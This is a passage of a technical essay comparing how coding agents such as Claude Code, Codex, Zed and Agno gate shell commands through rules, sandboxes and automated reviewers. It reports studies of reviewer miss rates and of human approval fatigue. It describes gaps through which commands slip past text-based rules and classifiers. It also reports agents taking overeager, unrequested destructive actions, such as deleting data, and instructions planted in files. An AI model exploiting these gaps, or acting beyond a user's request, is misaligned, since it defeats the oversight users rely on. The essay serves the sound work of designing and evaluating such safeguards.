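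Rules that try to control a command's arguments are even weaker, and Anthropic calls them fragile. In its example, a rule meant to let a download program contact only GitHub fails because the model can write the same request in several ways. Anthropic instead suggests blocking download programs in the shell and giving the model WebFetch, a dedicated tool for fetching web pages, with a rule that names the permitted site. This remedy goes back to a tool with a known field. Anthropic adds that WebFetch alone doesn't keep the agent off the network, because a shell can reach any address.

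Some programs exist to run other programs. The checker strips a few of them as wrappers, and a general rule never approves certain others, such as `watch`, which repeats a command at intervals. Many more, including `npx`, `docker exec` and `devbox run`, run a command inside a prepared environment. A rule that allows everything after `devbox run` permits any command. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command, such as `Bash(devbox run npm test)`.

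A rule also applies to only one shell. Claude Code has a separate tool for PowerShell, the standard Windows shell, and a Bash rule doesn't restrict it. On Windows machines that have both, Claude Code turns the PowerShell tool off by default as soon as the user denies any Bash command, so that the model can't run the forbidden command through PowerShell.

A user can add a hook that checks the complete command more strictly, but the hook, like the built-in checker, has to infer from the command's text what a program will do.

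### The same problem in Zed and Agno

Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, also splits chained commands. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, it checks each part of a line such as `echo hello && rm file` against the user's patterns. It does this for more than a dozen shells. Deny patterns take priority over patterns that require confirmation, which take priority over allow patterns, as in Claude Code.

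Zed has far fewer built-in rules for commands. A few fixed terminal rules, which no setting can override, block the recursive deletion of critical folders such as the user's home directory. Zed has no built-in list of harmless commands. The agent asks before running any command, even `ls`, until the user writes a pattern or changes the default. Zed's developers therefore don't have to decide which forms of `ps` or `which` are safe, but each user has to make some of those decisions.

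Those decisions are easy to get slightly wrong. One of Zed's example configurations allows `git` followed by `status`, `log`, `diff` or `branch`. The first three normally just display information, but `git branch` can also delete branches when given certain options, and a user who copies the example allows that too. Zed provides a "Test Your Rules" checker for trying patterns before relying on them, but it only helps with commands the user thinks to test.

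Agno, a framework for building agents, relies on the shell more than Claude Code does. Agno's *Coding* describes a toolkit that gives an agent four tools by default, for reading, editing and writing files and for running shell commands. The toolkit also has separate `grep`, `find` and `ls` tools, but a developer has to turn them on.

Agno's default settings allow only certain program names in the shell and check any file paths visible in a command against the project folder. The documentation warns that an allowed program still runs with all the file, environment and network permissions of the process that started it. If Agno allows a test runner, for example, the tests can open any file the user can, including files whose paths don't appear in the command. Agno recommends human supervision for untrusted prompts and running the agent inside a sandbox for untrusted code.

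## The case for a shell that is sandboxed or reviewed automatically

Agno's warning about test runners applies to every command checker, because a command's text often doesn't show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and compile a project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. What both commands do depends on the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. The "clean" instructions might delete only the `build` folder in one project, but delete the source code and the Git history in another. The command checker and a user who reads the permission prompt would see the same text in both projects.

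Parsing the command better can't help here, because the difference is in another file. But a harness can limit what a command can reach, whatever the command does. It can also run the command where mistakes can be undone and check what changed, or have a second model compare the action with the user's request.

If these methods work well, the choice between file tools and a shell matters much less. A search and a deletion script run under the same limits, so nobody has to maintain a list of safe forms of `find`. The model can write whatever commands suit the task, and the harness can show permission prompts only for the few that need to exceed those limits.

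### The Codex sandbox

OpenAI built Codex largely on this principle. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes.

| Mode | What Codex can do without approval |
| :- | :- |
| `read-only` | Read files, but not edit them or run other commands |
| `workspace-write` | Read files, edit them inside the workspace and run routine commands there |
| `danger-full-access` | Run commands with no file or network limits from the sandbox |

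Most local work uses `workspace-write`. The workspace is the current folder and the system's temporary folders, plus any folders the user adds. Commands have no network access in this mode unless the user turns it on. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a few folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's history. In the Makefile example, this would protect the Git history but not the source code. Codex recommends `read-only` mode instead when a user starts it in a folder without version control, presumably because the user would have no easy way to undo a bad change.

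The operating system enforces the limits. Codex uses Apple's Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, it uses `bubblewrap`, which starts other programs in a restricted environment, and a kernel feature that blocks certain requests to the operating system. Windows has a separate version of the sandbox.

The sandbox's limits apply to a process and to every process it starts. When the model runs `npm test`, the shell starts npm, npm starts the project's test script, and the script may start a dozen more programs. If a test tries to write to the developer's home folder, the operating system blocks the write, no matter which program attempted it or what the command looked like.

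The sandbox therefore reduces the ambient authority that an ordinary command gets from its user. It falls short of the least privilege Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, since a search for one word still runs with permission to edit the whole workspace. But it applies the same limits even to programs the harness's developers have never heard of.

### Approval at the boundary

A separate setting, the approval policy, determines when Codex asks the user for approval. Under `untrusted`, it asks before running any command outside a set of known safe reads. Under `on-request`, it runs commands in the sandbox and asks only when one needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. Under `never`, it doesn't ask and does what it can within those limits. The usual combination is `workspace-write` with `on-request`.

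That changes which commands interrupt the developer in `/home/maya/shop`. The table compares it with Claude Code in Manual mode, without a sandbox or saved rules.

| Command | Claude Code, Manual mode | Codex, usual settings |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `grep -rni timeout src` | Runs | Runs |
| `npm test` | Prompts | Runs in the sandbox |
| `find build -type f -delete` | Prompts | Runs in the sandbox |
| `npm install` | Prompts | Prompts if it needs the network |
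| `git commit` | Prompts | Prompts, because it writes to `.git` |

The deletion runs because the files are inside the workspace. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025) reproduces instructions for the model to request approval before taking a destructive action the user hadn't asked for. This adds some protection, but only if the model follows the instruction, whereas the operating system enforces the sandbox.

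The model can request approval as part of its tool call. The default shell tool described in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes a `with_escalated_permissions` field, for commands that must run without sandbox restrictions, and a `justification` field, for a one-sentence reason. The model writes the justification, just as it writes the description in a Claude Code prompt. Approving such a request matters more than an ordinary approval because the command then runs outside the sandbox.

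Users can write rules that allow, forbid or require approval for running a command outside the sandbox, based on how the command begins. These rules match text, so they have the same weaknesses as text matching in Claude Code, but they apply to far fewer commands.

The sandbox also has a gap in every mode. Bolin notes that it covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user connects through MCP, a standard for linking agents to outside services, must supply their own safeguards. Codex requires approval when a connected tool labels its action destructive, but it relies on the tool's developer to apply that label.

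### How Codex reads files

According to OpenAI, Codex reads text files through the shell. Bolin's sample list of tools from January 2026 contained a shell, a planning tool, web search and a user-connected weather service. OpenAI also describes `apply_patch` for edits and `view_image` for pictures. Neither the list nor these descriptions include a default tool for reading or searching text files.

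*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists `read_file` and `list_dir` among Codex's built-in tools. OpenAI's guide also uses those names in a sample prompt, but presents such tools as an option for developers who build their own harness. According to the guide, replacing terminal commands with dedicated tools "generally works well", especially when a tool's name, inputs and output resemble the original command. This resemblance helps because the model was trained mainly with a terminal tool. In 2025, OpenAI had advised developers to keep only a terminal and `apply_patch`.

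A dedicated read tool would do little to reduce prompts in Codex, because a shell command that reads a project file already runs without approval inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that lets users deny commands access to chosen paths.

### Claude Code's Bash sandbox

Claude Code also has a sandbox, but only for Bash commands. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, permission modes control whether Claude Code asks before an action, and the sandbox limits what the action can reach once it runs. Permission rules cover every tool, including Read and Edit, which don't run as Bash commands.

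The sandbox works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, and users have to turn it on. If they choose its "auto-allow" setting, sandboxed commands can run in Manual mode without prompts. Deny rules still block commands, and an ask rule for a particular command, such as `git push`, still produces a prompt. A developer could let the agent run tests without prompts and still approve each push.

Claude Code users have two kinds of protection for the same project. The operating system limits sandboxed commands, and the harness's own checks limit the file tools. Users have more to configure than in Codex, where most work goes through the shell, but their rules still protect files when the sandbox is off.

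### What a sandbox costs

The Codex sandbox works on macOS without setup, but on Linux OpenAI tells users to install `bubblewrap` first, and some distributions restrict a kernel feature that it needs. Ubuntu 24.04 users may also have to load a security profile. The sandbox may not work inside a Docker container. In that case, OpenAI advises making the container itself the boundary and running Codex inside it with full access, which leaves everything else in the container exposed.

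Blocked network access is a more frequent nuisance. It helps keep secrets on the machine, but it stops the agent from downloading a library or calling a service that the tests need. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex has a setup phase that can use the network to install what the project needs, after which the agent works offline unless the user enables access. Codex removes any secrets stored for the setup before the agent starts.

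Local users can permit a list of sites instead. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI does this for its own staff. The company requires the sandbox, allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Somebody has to keep such a list up to date. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

Sandbox limits that don't suit the work can also leave users unprotected. Zhong and colleagues reviewed public incident reports and found that some sandboxes blocked test suites and builds, and that repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox then pushed users to disable it.

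A sandbox's more basic limitation is that it controls only what a command can reach. Codex's default limits allow a command to delete either old build files or a week's unsaved work inside the workspace. Tighter limits would prevent both, but also most of the editing that the user wants. To tell the two deletions apart, the harness needs access to the user's request.

### Auto mode's three tiers

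Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to decide which commands may run. Those commands keep the user's full access unless the user also turns on a sandbox.

The harness sorts tool calls into three tiers. The first covers a fixed list of read-only tools, plus calls that match the user's narrower allow rules. The second covers edits inside the project. Calls in these two tiers run without review. All other calls, including shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project, go to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

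The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no to whether the harness should block the call, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most calls pass and run immediately. If the answer is yes, the model receives the same material again, with instructions to reason carefully before it decides. Because reasoning takes time and money, the classifier reasons only about doubtful calls.

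Anthropic also restricts what the classifier can read. In the March 2026 design, it received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore couldn't use its explanations to influence the classifier's decision, and instructions planted in a file didn't reach the classifier directly. In Anthropic's tests, adding the omitted material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Without it, though, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the job's number came from a real search or the model invented it.

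Fixed instructions tell the classifier to judge an action by its real effect and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. More than twenty rules described what to block, including irreversible deletions, sending out internal data and disabling logs. After a block, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the harness prompts the user.

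### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions that employees had either refused at the time or flagged afterwards, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
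| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Careful reasoning removed nearly all the unnecessary blocks, but it also let through more dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because an agent would be slow to use if one in twelve of its calls were blocked needlessly. The full system would block about 40 of the 10,000 ordinary calls (0.4%), and the agent usually needs one more attempt after each block.

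The 17% is about nine of only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 17% also covers only actions that were already dangerous, which are rare, so it doesn't mean that 17% of the agent's actions in auto mode are harmful.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this with different instructions but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks. It concluded that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully approve every action.

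Anthropic has changed the system considerably since then. The classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default instead of Sonnet 4.6, and it also reads the user's project notes in `CLAUDE.md`. The list of blocked actions has grown, with additions such as printing a working password into the conversation and disabling tests that guard a program's security. Some rules are looser. For example, the agent may now push changes to the project's main branch, which the March rules prohibited.

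Other changes give the classifier better evidence. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the classifier. The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But it rereads these from the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee. The March error rates apply to an older model with a shorter list of rules, so they are only a rough guide to the current version.

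### Review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex also has an automated reviewer, but it reviews fewer actions. When a user turns it on, it decides requests that would otherwise prompt the user, such as a command that needs to leave the sandbox. Actions that stay inside the sandbox run without review. The reviewer always refuses actions it rates as a critical risk, and it approves high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

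OpenAI reports that Codex sessions with this reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it reviews. The approval rate shows that the reviewer rarely blocks ordinary work, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the reviewer catches. OpenAI tested that separately, using some artificial cases because its own staff's sessions contained too few dangerous requests.

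Codex and Claude Code therefore have different weaknesses. A Codex reviewer never examines a harmful deletion inside the workspace, while Claude Code's classifier examines it but may misjudge it. Codex compensates by firmly limiting everything else. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* likewise advises users to adjust the sandbox first instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

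Neither reviewer completely solves the Makefile problem. A model given the user's request can flag deleting source code as going too far, but only if it has information showing that the command will do that. Two research projects try to supply this information.

### Holding changes back with YoloFS

YoloFS, built by Zhong and colleagues, is a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real files. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original untouched. Later commands get the new version, so the agent can carry on as if the change had taken effect. The agent can't commit its own changes. At the end of the session, the user reviews which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and then commits or discards the changes.

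YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and gives the agent a summary of what that command changed. If a formatting tool deletes the documentation, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps a log of the abandoned attempt for the user to inspect.

Staging can't undo a read once the agent has seen a password, so YoloFS checks reads of sensitive paths before they happen. Suppose a project depends on a malicious library whose build script tries to read the developer's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. A normal permission prompt would show an ordinary build command. YoloFS lets the build start, pauses it when the script tries to open the key, and asks the user about that file. If the user refuses, that refusal can apply to every program that later tries to open the file.

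Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a code check or an installation, also damaged files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one project, where it examined a compiled program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the result. For example, one deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent treated this as normal.

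The damage in those three cases was only staged, so the user could have rejected it. Zhong and colleagues therefore count all 11 projects as protected, but that assumes the user studies the final list of changes. A tired user could approve a long list as quickly as a single command.

Codex asked the user for permission in all 11 projects because its sandbox had blocked the command. The researchers didn't count this as success, since the prompt showed the command but not its hidden effects.

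On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 without YoloFS. Codex also needed 0.4 decisions per task. But the researchers told every agent to use shell commands, so the comparison leaves out dedicated file tools, which can read files inside a project without an approval prompt.

### Running first and deciding afterwards

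In October 2026, Wu and colleagues introduced Caper, which combines a sandbox, a record of a command's effects and an automated reviewer. The agent works in a container without network access. When it proposes a shell command, Caper takes a snapshot of the container, runs the command and holds back the output. Caper records the actions of the command and any programs it started, then condenses them into a short report for the reviewer.

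The report covers changed files, attempted network connections, output, and reads of files that hold passwords or keys. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. A typical report is 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record. The reviewer gets the report along with the user's request, the conversation and the command. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result and passes the output to the agent. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

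In one test, the user asked the agent to update a database with `make migrate`. The command updated the database but also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update script, which left the tables intact. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the original command in the same task.

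Wu and colleagues used two sets of tests. SABER contains 682 tasks in which the obvious way to do a reasonable job can cause harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. The danger can come from instructions planted in a file, the agent's own mistake, or a user request that turns out to be dangerous. The researchers built the other set, YoloFS-Ext, from Zhong and colleagues' projects. It has 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool that the user wants to run also destroys a file. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is a mistake.

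The table gives some of the results. CARE is a command checker that passes unclear cases to a model.

| System | SABER: harm | SABER: done safely | YoloFS-Ext: harm | YoloFS-Ext: done safely | Safe twins blocked |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
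| Caper in Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

CARE and auto mode did little against hidden damage, as expected of systems that work from text. The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper in Claude Code, where both used the same agent and reviewing model. Caper reduced harm by about a third on SABER and by almost nine-tenths on YoloFS-Ext. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the auto mode figures don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it.

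YoloFS did worse than in its own evaluation, partly because these figures depend on the agent to undo the damage, which it did in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. On SABER, YoloFS ended with slightly more harm than no approval at all. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can undo a command that has already sent a password.

A further experiment helps explain Caper's advantage. When the reviewer had the conversation but no report, harm on YoloFS-Ext was 17.6%, and the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When the model then predicted each command's effects from its text and the files it used, harm fell to 3.9%, lower than Caper's 7.8%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. A strict reviewer can therefore prevent most hidden damage without running anything. Observed effects let the reviewer allow more harmless commands, which matters because users would soon turn off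 a reviewer that blocked most of them.

Caper also has drawbacks. On SABER, the agent safely completed fewer tasks than it did with no approval at all. The median review took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without a report, and the sandbox added half a second to each approved command. Caper can't undo anything that happens outside the container, so it has to keep the network closed or tightly controlled. It also needs a capable reviewer. With a weaker model, the report greatly reduced mistaken blocks, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

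The evidence is still limited. Wu and colleagues ran each task once per system, and they designed YoloFS-Ext around the kind of hidden damage that Caper can observe. Neither set of tests includes an attacker who knows about Caper and adapts to it.

### What file tools still save

Dedicated file tools are still useful in these designs because a harness can often exempt them from review. Each check by Claude Code's classifier sends part of the conversation to another model, and the command can't run until the answer comes back. On Enterprise plans and paid API accounts, these checks also count towards the customer's usage. File reads and edits inside the project avoid both the delay and the charge.

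In the timeout example, a Grep call would run immediately, while the same search through the shell may have to wait for the classifier. Each delay is minor, but they add up over hundreds of tool calls. On macOS and Linux, users can avoid some of the waiting by restoring Grep.

Caper makes a similar exception for edits. It runs shell commands before judging them because their text reveals so little, but a call to an edit tool states the change before it runs, so Wu and colleagues leave those calls to the harness. An edit can still do harm by itself, for example by overwriting an important setting, and Caper wouldn't review it.

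With Codex's usual settings, a separate read tool mostly loses its advantage of avoiding approval prompts, because a `cat` command inside the sandbox needs neither a prompt nor a review. The tool would need another benefit, such as returning better results to the model.

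## How many prompts each design removes, and what the remaining prompts catch

A good command checker removes about as many approval prompts as dedicated file tools do, and a sandbox removes far more, as a worked example shows.

### A session of 100 tool calls

Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls while adding a feature to the project in `/home/maya/shop`: 60 searches and file reads, 25 edits and 15 other commands. The other commands are eight test runs, three read-only Git commands such as `git status`, two package installations and two commits. Every call does one thing and stays inside the project folder. The developer has saved no permission rules, approves every prompt and never chooses "don't ask again".

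Each design needs a further assumption:

- With a plain shell, the agent does everything through commands, including edits, and the developer approves each one.
- With dedicated file tools, searches and reads run without a prompt. Edits prompt, and so do all shell commands, because this harness has no command checker.
- With a command checker, the harness recognises all 60 searches and reads and the three Git commands as read-only. Edits and the remaining commands prompt.
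- With a sandbox, the harness uses Codex's usual settings. Only the installations, which need the network, and the commits, which write to `.git`, prompt.

| Design | Searches and reads (60) | Edits (25) | Other commands (15) | Total prompts |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Shell, every command approved by hand | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| Dedicated file tools | 0 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Shell with a command checker | 0 | 25 | 12 | 37 |
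| Sandboxed shell | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

File tools and the command checker remove the same 60 prompts. The checker also removes the three for Git, but if it failed to recognise one search in twenty, the extra prompts would bring its total to 40, the same as with file tools. Adding search and read tools to a harness with a good checker therefore saves the user almost no prompts.

The first row probably overstates how many prompts a plain shell causes, because a model can join several searches into one command. If each command did two searches or reads, the developer would see 70 prompts instead of 100.

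The sandbox removes another 33 prompts, for the edits and test runs. The operating system limits what those calls can do, so the developer no longer has to approve each one. The four remaining prompts are all requests to go beyond those limits.

A developer can get close to the sandbox's prompt total without using a sandbox. Choosing "don't ask again" at the first edit and the first test run would remove 31 later prompts, leaving nine with file tools or six with the checker. But the agent would then edit the project and run its tests without further approval or operating-system limits.

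### Measured reductions

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025), which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic gave no sample size or method. Claude Code already let the agent read files and run a few safe commands, such as `echo` and `cat`, without asking, so the 84% reduction was in the prompts that remained.

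An 84% reduction isn't realistic for a developer who reviews every edit individually, as in the session above. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so in Manual mode the 25 edits would still trigger prompts. The total could fall from 37 to 25 at best, a cut of about a third. Anthropic may have seen a larger reduction because its staff approved edits for whole sessions at a time, or because their agents ran many more commands for each edit.

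Zhong and colleagues counted prompts in their 112 simple file tasks, and the counts differ sharply by location. The table gives the average number of times the user had to respond per task.

| Agent | Inside the project | Outside the project |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Codex | 0 | 0.8 |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Claude Code | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Codex, the only one of the four agents with its sandbox on by default, never interrupted the user for work inside the project. Its advantage shrank when the task involved files outside the project. Thirteen of the eighteen kinds of operation in these tasks changed something, so the results mostly concern prompts that neither a read tool nor a command checker would remove.

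Neither measurement isolates the effect of dedicated file tools. Under the harness's rules, these tools remove 60 prompts in the example, but the number in practice depends on how often an agent searches and reads files.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Removing an approval prompt also removes a chance for a person to stop an action, so the value of removing one depends on what people catch when prompted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on what they catch.

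A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

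The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and subtraction gives the other two numbers in this table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this experiment, if the testers had reviewed every command that auto mode's automated reviewer allowed, they would have caught only six more.

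The testers also did worse as sessions got longer. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same throughout.

With 1,053 testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction. The larger doubt is whether the testers behaved like developers at work. They weren't working in their own code, and a destructive command in a practice environment couldn't harm anything they cared about, so some may have read the command and approved it anyway. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could also have made them more careful than usual.

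Anthropic also sells auto mode, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several plans. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused during the study. Those refusals matter because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. In Anthropic's March test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls, which suggests that it doesn't refuse everything, but that test used different commands and an earlier version of auto mode.

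Data from real sessions show the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

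But users chose their own mode, and people who use auto mode may differ in their work or habits. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so the percentages aren't rates of harm in ordinary use.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March 2026, it put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are probably routine, so a developer who read every prompt carefully might approve 97% of them too. The rate would be alarming if many of the commands were dangerous.

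Anthropic compares this with how users respond when Claude presents a plan for approval. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, so they evidently don't approve everything an agent shows them. However, a plan gives them many more reasons to object, such as the wrong library or a missing feature, while there is little to disagree with in a request to run the tests. The difference is consistent with people approving prompts without checking them, but the planted command is much better evidence.

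Developers differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default, though these answers could overlap. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

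*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

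Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard about more incidents and approved more requests. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and neither used a random sample of developers.

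Users can also supervise an agent by interrupting it while it works. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. A user with a high approval rate may therefore still be monitoring the agent. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time, which may not be possible with a fast deletion.

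### How users escape prompts

Some users remove prompts by writing permission rules so broad that little remains for a person to review. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever program the model gives it, so allowing one permits nearly as much as allowing any shell command.

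Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all these users or only of those with rules. The share of users who have in effect allowed any shell command to run without a prompt could therefore be from about a quarter to nearly half.

Other users skip the rules altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Those are very different choices, since clicking "don't ask again" may only allow `npm test` in one project. More worryingly, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

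In the worked example, the developer who faces 40 prompts may allow all Python commands after the tenth, and the agent can then do almost anything through a Python script without asking. A design that prompts often can therefore protect less than a sandbox that prompts four times, because its user is more likely to turn the prompts off.

Zhong and colleagues found signs of the same problem in 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw without showing harm. They judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, was a factor in 105 of the reports.

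In 80 reports, the user had let the agent approve its own actions automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, as in the Makefile example. Showing fewer prompts wouldn't make those commands easier to judge.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. That is plausible, but the counts don't establish it, and they can't show that the same users would have refused the harmful action if the harness had prompted them. Public reports also leave out successes, because people are more likely to post about a folder an agent deleted than about a deletion they refused.

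Of the 207 reports that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% concerned overwritten or altered files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Prompts for searches and reads could have helped mainly with the leaks. The prompts that remain when an agent uses file tools or a checker cover the actions behind most of the recorded damage.

### Does removing harmless prompts improve attention?

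Supporters of file tools can argue that, besides saving clicks, removing the 60 prompts for searches and reads should make a dangerous request easier to notice among the other 40, if harmless prompts use up a developer's attention. Anthropic's study is consistent with this. In the worked example, a developer with a plain shell would pass 50 prompts halfway through the session and enter the range where testers caught only about 5%, while a developer with file tools or a checker would never reach that range.

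Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts the argument into a formula. A reviewer who has already handled *n* prompts catches a dangerous one with probability

```
r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))
```

where *C* is the number of prompts the reviewer can handle before tiring. Each prompt after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. If *C* is 25, a reviewer who has handled 40 prompts still catches 70% of dangerous actions, while one who has handled 100 catches 20%.

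Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With *C* at 25, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through, including those the system ran without asking, because the reviewer stayed more alert.

This result comes from a simulation and follows from its assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions. If fewer prompts only kept reviewers at that level, they would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands.

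Anthropic's length effect may have other causes too. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through them quickly, and they had also been working for longer. Anthropic didn't report how the vendor chose when to present the dangerous command or what the earlier prompts were about. Claude Code doesn't normally prompt for reads inside a project, so most of those prompts were probably about edits and commands. The study may therefore contain almost no evidence about read prompts.

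Allowing reads without prompts might have delayed approval fatigue in Claude Code, but fatigue still appeared within weeks of launch. According to Anthropic, at launch the tool allowed reads and required approval for writes, shell commands and network access, much like the second row of the worked example.

The closest experiment comes from outside software development. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

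One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For a second group, a model had already allowed eight of the necessary actions, so the group saw ten prompts, including all seven for unrequested actions. This is close to what file tools do, since it removes only harmless prompts. A third group wrote rules in advance for four categories of action, choosing whether to allow each one, require a prompt or forbid it.

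| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model removed harmless prompts | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% |

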